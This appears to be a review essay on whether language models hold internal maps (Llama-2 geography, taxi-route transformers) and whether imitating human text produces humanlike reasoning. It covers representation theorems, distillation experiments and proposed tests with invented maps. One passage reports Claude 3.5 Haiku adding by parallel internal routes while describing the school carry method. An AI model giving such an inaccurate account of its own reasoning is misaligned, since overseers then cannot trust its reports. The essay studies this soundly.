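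To test whether the model represents longitude as a loop, the team divided cities with many Wikipedia readers into three eastward stretches. The agreement was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the date line to Manhattan. If the model arranged all cities along one straight line from the Americas to Japan, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would put American cities in reverse order, because Los Angeles would lie beyond Manhattan. The high score on the last stretch therefore counts against a single straight line. But in a space of 768 dimensions, one direction could order the cities of North America correctly even if the whole set didn't form a ring. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model "may" represent longitude as a circle, and they plan to test this by projecting cities onto a circle instead of an axis.

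### Whether models use their maps

Gurnee and Tegmark examined individual neurons for signs that the model uses the map. They found neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and whose activity tracks where a place lies. When they held one of these neurons at zero in the 7-billion-parameter model, the predictions that worsened most included "Europe" after a passage about Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Setting another neuron to zero disrupted predictions of climate labels. Changing the activity of a neuron that tracks time shifted the decade the model gave for songs, films and books. The first two tests show that neurons aligned with the map contribute to some geographical predictions. They don't show that the model measures distances on the map, since a neuron that is active for any place in Europe could have the same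 effects.

Researchers can test a model's use of a map more fully when they have the complete true map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built turn-by-turn routes from the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next turn from the origin, destination and turns so far. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of models learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise and a third from random walks.

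The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, they usually found the shortest route, and a probe could apparently read the taxi's location from their activity. Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random has no record of the board, yet more than 99 percent of its moves are legal because the columns are almost never full.

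Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. In the first, two routes end at the same intersection, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. In the second, the routes end at different intersections, and if a continuation is possible from only one of them, the model should accept it only after the route that ends there. The taxi models did poorly on both. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

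### Reopening the taxi model

An incoherent map would explain these failures, but so would a correct map combined with occasional errors in tracking the taxi's position. To decide between these explanations, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi model trained on random walks. They computed a signature vector for each intersection by taking the model's average activity there and subtracting its average over all intersections. On new rides, these signatures identified the taxi's location with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. A linear probe also predicted latitude and longitude from the signatures with an R² of 0.99. The same probe reached about 0.5 on an untrained copy of the network, which is another reason to be careful with probe scores that have no baseline.

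The researchers then tested whether the model uses this record of its position to navigate. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn from its goal, and intersection T is also one turn from the goal but requires a different turn. The researchers subtracted X's signature from the model's activity and added T's. If the model uses the record, it should now produce the correct turn from T. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they used the signatures of random intersections and 0 percent when they changed nothing.

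Beckmann and colleagues tested for streets in a similar way, by inserting an intersection's signature, supplying a turn and checking which other signature grew most. For 77 percent of 8,934 streets, it was the signature of the correct next intersection. The model also has a separate representation of the direction to the goal. When they removed it, at least 99.5 percent of turns remained legal, but the share of the longest rides that reached their goal fell from 94 to 23 percent.

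Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap between the signatures. The network has to fit more than 4,500 signatures into 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among them falls in only 244 dimensions. When a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its goal, which almost never happens in the training data, the signature of its true location weakens. Another intersection's signature can then become stronger, and the model may produce a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. When a pair of routes failed Vafa's first test, Beckmann and colleagues could still read the correct shared intersection from the model's activity at the end of each route.

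If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signature should help. When the researchers added it after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success with detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. This eliminated most of the illegal rides, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed, so weak tracking of position may not be the whole problem.

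This reanalysis changes the conclusion only for the models trained on random walks. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of intersections, and the model could not handle the detours. The model trained on noisy shortest routes did little better. Vafa and colleagues' description fits these two models well. A driver who follows only the best routes can predict the next turn without learning how the rest of the city's streets connect, but that approach works less well on random walks.

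In 2025, Vafa and another team published a follow-up. According to Beckmann and colleagues, it found limits in how well models transfer what they learn to tasks with the same underlying structure. The models tended to group states that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi model too, but regard it as useful. If the model confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next turn will still be legal, and it can use its record of earlier positions to correct the mistake.

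### The model's map and the hippocampal map

The taxi model resembles the brain's navigation system more closely than Llama-2 does:

| | Hippocampus and entorhinal cortex | Llama-2 | Taxi model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose position | Mainly the animal's own | That of the place named in the text | The taxi's |
| What updates it | Movement and sensory cues | A new place name | Each turn in the sequence |
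| New environments | Place cells form a new map | One map, learned in training | One city, learned in training |
| Code | Place cells and grid cells | Directions across many neurons, plus some location-sensitive neurons | Overlapping signatures, one for each intersection |

A place cell's activity depends on where the animal is, whereas Llama-2's activity for "Paris" depends on where Paris is, and the model has no location of its own on the map. In this respect, the model's map is more like a person's knowledge of geography than their sense of where they are. But the brain's map can also represent places other than the animal's current location, as when the position encoded by a rat's grid cells sweeps ahead of the rat's body.

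In the Llama-2 experiments, each name produces its own coordinates, so the model doesn't have to carry a position forward from one name to the next. The taxi model does carry its position forward. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the record of position from earlier steps, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Erasing the record of earlier turns left it at 99 percent. The model therefore combines its latest position with its latest turn instead of reworking the whole route, which is close to path integration. But it receives turns as exact symbols, whereas an animal has to estimate its speed and direction from noisy signals.

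**New environments.** When a rat enters a different room, its place cells remap, so a cell may fire at an unrelated spot or fall silent. Grid cells in the same module keep their positions relative to one another, so the brain can reuse part of its mapping system in each new room. Llama-2 and the taxi model formed their maps through long training on one world. The small maze models of Baumgartner and colleagues are more like the brain in this respect, because one of them could find routes through a maze after reading a single walk through it.

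A probe reads latitude from Llama-2 by combining thousands of neurons, so its success doesn't show whether any single neuron fires in a lattice pattern or at a particular place. The neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark singled out vary with location across the whole world, whereas a grid cell fires in a repeating pattern. Each of the taxi model's signatures stands for one spot, as a place cell does, but the signatures are overlapping patterns across the network, and no single neuron needs to stand for a spot. Their geometry also differs from that of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the signatures into clusters, which matched the intersections' sets of legal turns much better than their locations (0.57 against 0.19, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Although the network had a position to track, it arranged its map largely by what helps it predict the next token.

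The task-constraint explanation accounts for much of this difference. A network can complete the sentence about Mount Etna by retrieving the volcano's continent, without path integration, so predicting text gives no general reason to expect grid cells. Predicting taxi routes does require path integration, but the taxi model meets only some of the explanation's other conditions. It must track position, and it has fewer dimensions than there are intersections. It fails others because its activity can be negative and the effect of a turn depends on the local streets. Turning north may move the taxi one block at one intersection and be impossible at the next, so no single rule for moving north works everywhere.

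Karkada and colleagues suggest a link between their theory and grid cells, because the theory produces waves and a grid cell's firing pattern looks like a few overlapping waves. They propose that learning to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would create such representations. But each wave in their theory is a direction in the activity of a whole population, and the longest waves are the strongest. A hexagonal lattice needs several waves of the same, fairly short wavelength in a single neuron. Non-negative activity and a preferred spatial scale would produce that lattice, but word statistics provide neither.

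No published study appears to have compared a language model's map directly with recordings of place cells or grid cells. Gurnee and Tegmark mention these cells only as a possible source of ideas for language model research. The taxi model would be a more practical starting point for a comparison than Llama-2. People with implanted electrodes could learn a simulated district by driving through it, and a small model could learn the same streets from written routes. Researchers could then use activity from both systems at the same intersections to compare which intersections each represents as similar. They could also check whether those intersections are close together on the map or have the same exits.

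## Whether imitating human text produces humanlike reasoning

People who hope that language models reason as humans do usually argue first that a model that predicts human writing well enough must represent things as people do, and second that a system that represents things as people do probably reasons as they do too. Reasoning is "humanlike" here if the system reaches its answers by steps similar to a person's, so that on new problems it would succeed and fail where a person would.

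In 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, built a safety plan around AI that emulates human reasoning. In *Cognitive Emulation*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed building such systems so that people could understand them and predict their limits. They didn't expect imitation training alone to achieve this. They wanted AI with as few opaque parts as possible, so that developers could follow the systems' reasoning.

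Others put more trust in training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread but rarely stated hope that good internal representations develop on their own as models get more data and computing power. Koepke and colleagues write that some supporters of training on text alone think the Platonic hypothesis vindicates their approach, because if every medium leads to the same representation, text will do as well as any other.

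Even if the argument that imitating human text produces humanlike reasoning is sound, it would apply only partly to today's leading models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. The argument is most likely to hold for a model trained only on human text.

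### What exactly equal outputs would prove

A theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gives the first step its best support. It covers models that assign probabilities to their possible outputs by the rule

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The vector f(x) is the model's last-layer representation of the text, g(y) is a vector for the token, and the sum runs over all the tokens y′. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are models of this form. If two such models assign the same next-token probabilities as each other after every text, then a single linear map converts one model's f into the other's.

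The proof compares two tokens, A and B. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, which leaves

log [ p(A | x) / p(B | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(A) − g(B) )

Models with equal probabilities have equal log odds, so the right-hand side must be the same in both. Suppose each model's vectors have two entries. In the first model, the token vectors differ by (1, 0) for one pair of tokens and by (0, 1) for another, so the two log odds are the two entries of f. In the second model, the same pairs differ by (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the first model represents a text as (2, 1), its log odds are 2 and 1, and the second model can produce the same log odds only with the vector (1, 0). If the first represents another text as (0, 3), the second must also use (0, 3). For any text, halving the first entry of the first model's vector and subtracting that half from the second entry gives the second model's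 vector.

Longer vectors need more pairs of tokens, one pair for each entry, and the differences must point in independent directions. A language model can easily meet these requirements because it has far more tokens than entries in its vectors.

Two models can produce exactly equal outputs and still have different geometries. The two texts in the example have an inner product of 3 in the first model and 0 in the second. If a linear probe can read a property from one model, a suitably converted probe can read it from the other, so the models match in decodable content, but their kernels can differ. The theorem covers only the last layer, so it leaves open how each model arrived at its final vector.

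Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that trained models came closer to this linear relation as network size, data and training increased. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) suggests that such results could explain the convergence behind the Platonic hypothesis. It also points out that Roeder's theorem relates two learned representations only to each other, not to the true structure behind the data.

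The theorem does not cover brains. Nobody has shown that people choose words by comparing one internal vector with a fixed list of word vectors. The proof also requires both systems to have vectors of the same length, and it is unclear what that length would be in a brain. Finally, a language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, so a perfect predictor would match the mixture of everything they might write next, which no single brain produces.

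### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

No language model predicts human text perfectly, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for outputs that are nearly equal. A common measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p and q are the two systems' probabilities for each token, and researchers average the result over many texts. KL divergence is also the measure that matters for imitation training, because a model's average prediction error on human text equals the KL divergence between the writers' probabilities and the model's, plus a constant that training can't change.

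*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while their representations remain far from linearly related. This can happen because unlikely tokens barely affect the KL divergence but can strongly affect the representation. Suppose two models read "The capital of France is" and both give "Paris" nearly all the probability. One gives "Lyon" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "banana" 1 in 100 million, and the other swaps these values. The swap adds about 0.0009 to the KL divergence but changes the log odds of "Lyon" against "banana" from 9.2 to −9.2. In Roeder's proof, the log odds determine the representation.

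The team showed this with pairs of artificial models, raising the models' confidence without changing how each one represented its inputs. As confidence rose, the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 when a linear map converts one into the other, never rose above 0.001.

They also looked for dissimilar representations in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Two networks with the same design performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. However, one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses, and their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Similar performance therefore doesn't ensure similar representations. This result doesn't directly test the theorem about nearly equal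 outputs, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. The networks' last layer also had only two dimensions, so they may have had to place some of the ten categories arbitrarily. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identifies a kind of closeness that does give a guarantee. Logits are the inner products f(x) · g(y), before the model turns them into probabilities. If two models' logits are close on average, their last-layer representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence can guarantee close logits only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, and even then the guarantee is weak:

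(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 230,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

The team then tested what a student network learns by copying a teacher network. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird and to represent attributes such as the colour of a bird's crest. The students learned from the teacher's outputs, and the team checked whether a linear probe could still read the attributes from each student's last layer:

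| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of attribute probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained to minimise KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained to match logits | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

Chance accuracy for the probe is 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence therefore matched its teacher's answers but lost almost all the information about the attributes that the probe could detect.

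A language model can't match logits when its teachers are people, because a text records the word its writer chose but not the writer's log odds for the alternatives. The model trains on many similar texts, so it can estimate the odds of common continuations, but it has little evidence about rare ones.

Nielsen and colleagues' work shows that good imitation doesn't guarantee shared representations, but not that language models represent things differently from people. They note that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained in the usual way, and suggest that something else, such as the early course of training, may produce it. They also suggest that a small KL divergence might guarantee some other kind of similarity. They have not yet repeated the bird experiment with language models. Supporters of the first step therefore need evidence about the representations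 that real models learn.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues describe two networks that give the same outputs but differ internally. The example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by altering the parents' networks. One of the resulting pictures was a skull.

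The researchers gave a second network the same design as the first but random starting weights, then trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to output the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture, because every neuron in these networks responds to pixel coordinates.

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth, and changing one weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry,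 in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

Kumar and colleagues compare the bred network to a human brain and the SGD network to a language model trained to mimic the brain's outputs, though they call the analogy imperfect. The skull stands for a system's outputs for every possible input. No test of behaviour alone could distinguish the two networks, but they would differ greatly in how easily they learned to draw another face.

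The team found the same difference with two Picbreeder images besides the skull, and it remained when they used a more standard type of neuron. They also considered whether the SGD network might be just as orderly when viewed along different directions of activity, but found no sign of this.

The analogy is weakest on task difficulty. The SGD network had to reproduce a single picture, and its training did not reward using the same machinery for both halves. A language model has to predict text on an enormous range of subjects, and according to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions. The bred network also had an unusual history, because visitors kept choosing pictures whose descendants interested them, which may have favoured networks that change in orderly ways. But this also counts against the hopeful argument, because if a network's history shapes its internals,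 a language model that learns only from finished human text may miss whatever people gain from the way they develop.

Kumar and colleagues found a possible sign of fracture in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. When they changed the objects to three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects. Two questions with three trials each are weak evidence for this, since a single unreliable procedure could also be affected by the words around the numbers. They accept that such failures can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture might remain inside, as it does in the network that draws a perfect skull.

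A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), gives a more optimistic view of language models, reporting that the more striking signs of fracture are in older or smaller ones. For some topics, language models' activity varies in a regular pattern along only a few dimensions, which the paper takes as a sign of a good representation. It also cites a proposal that language models memorise their training data until there is more than a model of their size can store, and only then begin to generalise. If so, fracture may partly result from too little data. The paper finds that training a network to favour regular activity can make its internal patterns look more like those of Picbreeder networks.

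Even if large models are well organised, they need not be organised the way people are. There may be several tidy ways to represent the same subject, just as there are several tidy ways to write the same program.

### How free a network's internals are

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much a network's internal representations can vary when its outputs are fixed. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer and described every choice of weights that solves a given task perfectly. The hidden layer can represent the items in almost any arrangement, because the next layer can compensate for the arrangement. For example, they chose weights that arranged the items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs.

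They similarly adjusted a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while it still gave the same answer for every training image. Two networks can also have the same hidden representations but compute different things, because their output layers use those representations differently. The hopeful argument infers the same representations from the same outputs, then the same computation from the same representations, and neither step is logically valid.

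In practice, networks don't look like elephants. Braun and colleagues asked what might rule out such arbitrary arrangements. Being accurate on new data doesn't do so, and neither does being robust to noise in the inputs. Being robust to noise in the weights does. Consider a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and should output the input unchanged. The weights 1 and 1 work, and so do 10 and 0.1. If independent noise with variance s² disturbs each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

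s² (w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴

With s = 0.1, this is about 0.02 for the balanced weights and about 1 for the unbalanced ones. In larger networks, this pressure determines the similarities among the hidden representations, so that those similarities reflect the structure of the task.

Noise tolerance is a good reason to expect some agreement between brains and artificial networks. A brain's connections fluctuate, so it needs to tolerate noisy weights. Training artificial networks often favours small weights, which has a similar effect. But two networks can compute the same function without agreeing perfectly. Braun and colleagues found that a network that keeps its weights as small as possible can have a different kernel from one that keeps its hidden activity and output weights as small as possible. Their result also concerns one layer's representations of a set of items, whereas reasoning usually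 takes several steps.

### Adding one way and explaining another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to add 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining their results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

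Imitation training can explain why a model describes addition as people do but adds by a different method. Human texts contain many explanations of how to carry the 1, so a model can learn to write such explanations by copying them. But when a text doesn't show the working for a sum, the model has to learn its own method to predict the answer.

The finding is weaker evidence against the idea that imitating human text produces humanlike reasoning than it first seems. People also estimate sums and remember number facts, and they often misreport how they reached a conclusion. The model's two routes might therefore resemble quick mental arithmetic more than the school method. Showing this would require comparing the model's steps with people's steps, because the model's own explanation would not be evidence of the resemblance.

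### How much should a match raise our confidence?

The second step of the argument treats a shared representation as a sign of humanlike reasoning. A shared representation doesn't guarantee humanlike reasoning, and how strong a sign it is depends on how likely a match would be if the model did *not* reason like a person.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.30 that a certain language model's reasoning is humanlike. We then find that the geometry of its map of places matches a person's. If its reasoning is humanlike, we would have expected this match with a probability of 0.95, and if not, with a probability of 0.85. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

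(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 0.32

The match has barely changed our view. Now suppose we find a different sign, which has a probability of 0.70 in a humanlike reasoner and 0.10 in any other:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

The second sign is less likely to appear in a humanlike reasoner, but it is much better evidence because it is rare in other systems. The next table shows how the strength of a geometry match as evidence depends on how common such matches are among systems that don't reason like people, with the other numbers unchanged.

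| Probability of a match without humanlike reasoning | Probability of humanlike reasoning after a match |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 |

The Platonic hypothesis undermines the inference from matching representations to humanlike reasoning. If all capable systems converge on the same representation, those that reason in alien ways will converge on it too, so a match can't distinguish them from those that reason like people. A match would reveal more about a particular network's likeness to people if fewer kinds of systems converged.

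A probe can recover a rough map of the world from static word embeddings, which don't reason at all. This gives some reason to think that a model without humanlike reasoning is likely to match human maps of places. A detailed match would be less common and so more informative about reasoning, especially if it included features that depend on human limits or goals, as the Umwelt hypothesis would suggest.

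Comparisons of geometry are more useful for ruling out humanlike reasoning than for establishing it, because a failure to match would be more informative than a success. With the original numbers, the probability of finding no match is 0.05 for a humanlike reasoner and 0.15 for any other, so finding none would lower the probability of humanlike reasoning from 0.30 to 0.125.

### Do shared representations narrow the possible algorithms?

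Finding that a model shares people's representations could rule out many algorithms that people don't use, because a representation limits what a system can easily do with it. A model that represents numbers only by their approximate size can't add by carrying the 1, because it has no separate record of the digits. A model that represents four towns as the corners of a square can work out the direction from one to another in a single step, while one that stores only a list of roads has to follow them link by link.

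Suppose ten equally likely algorithms could produce a model's answers, and people use one of them. If only four, including the human one, could work with the geometry we find, the match raises the probability that the model uses the human algorithm from 1/10 to 1/4. This is a substantial change, and it is consistent with the earlier calculation. A match is less likely without humanlike reasoning if few other algorithms can use the same representation, so the reply is in effect an objection to the figure of 0.85.

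A more detailed match between representations rules out more ways of reasoning. A coarse map that groups cities by continent is compatible with nearly any way of answering questions about geography. A match in every layer would rule out much more, since it would constrain each intermediate step as well as the final result. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem could help establish such a match, because it extends a linear match at the last layer to the earlier ones, but nobody has shown that a brain and a language model meet its conditions.

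The reply also holds only if the model uses the representation, which Landau and Keren urge researchers to check. Inserting a different location into the taxi model's activity changed its next turn, which is evidence that it used the representation. Researchers have not yet run such a test on many of the maps they have found in language models with probes.

### Human errors on invented maps

Stronger evidence of humanlike reasoning would be a behavior that people show because of the distinctive way they reason. Errors can be more informative than correct answers, because any good method produces correct answers, but different methods fail on different questions.

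In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to think San Diego is west of Reno, although it is east. People seem to infer this from the positions of the states, since most of California lies west of Nevada. The error suggests that people store places in a hierarchy, with cities inside states, and fill in missing details from the larger units. A language model with a perfectly accurate internal map would be a poor match for people in this respect.

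*Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 for the same error by asking for the directions between well-known American cities. Like people, the models did worse on pairs where the positions of the larger regions containing the cities were misleading.

With real cities, however, a model can make a human error without reasoning as people do. People who wrongly believe that San Diego is west of Reno may write as if it were, and a model trained on their text can copy the mistake. It can also copy the correct answer from psychology textbooks and quiz books that explain the error. Neither answer would show how the model represents or works out directions.

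Invented maps avoid this problem, and Stevens and Coupe used some in their experiments. A new map could show an island with a western province, Alder, and an eastern province, Birch, separated by a border that slants west toward the south. The town of Marl, in Alder, is 60 km from the west coast. Tarn, farther south in Birch, is only 40 km from that coast. Marl is therefore east of Tarn, although its province is west of Tarn's. Researchers could teach this map to people and to a language model, then ask which town is farther west. A second group of people and a second copy of the model would learn the same town locations without the provinces. If both people and the model make more errors when the map has provinces, and on the same pairs of towns, they may be using the same shortcut.

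People in such a study answer from memory, but a model with the description in its prompt can look back at the distances. A fairer comparison would add the description to the model's training data, in many wordings, and leave it out of the prompt. Researchers should also test models before and after reinforcement learning, because rewarding correct answers might remove a shortcut the model learned from human text.

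Matching errors would show only that the model and people behave alike, and the two skull networks show that systems can behave alike while differing greatly inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in every observation and still respond differently to an intervention. Researchers could therefore change the model's internal record of Marl's province from Alder to Birch while leaving its record of the town's position unchanged. If the model uses the provinces as a shortcut, it should now be more likely to place Marl correctly, to the east of Tarn. The researchers could then tell people that Marl has joined Birch and see whether their answers shift in the same way.

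The language model might also make the error because grouping towns by province saves memory, which any system with limited capacity might learn to do. The error would then be another case of convergence, with the same weakness as a matching geometry. Researchers could test this by training networks on many invented maps without any human text. If these networks made the error as often as people do, it would be poor evidence of humanlike reasoning. If they rarely made it, while people and the language model often did, the error would be closer to the second sign in the calculation, the one that raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.75.
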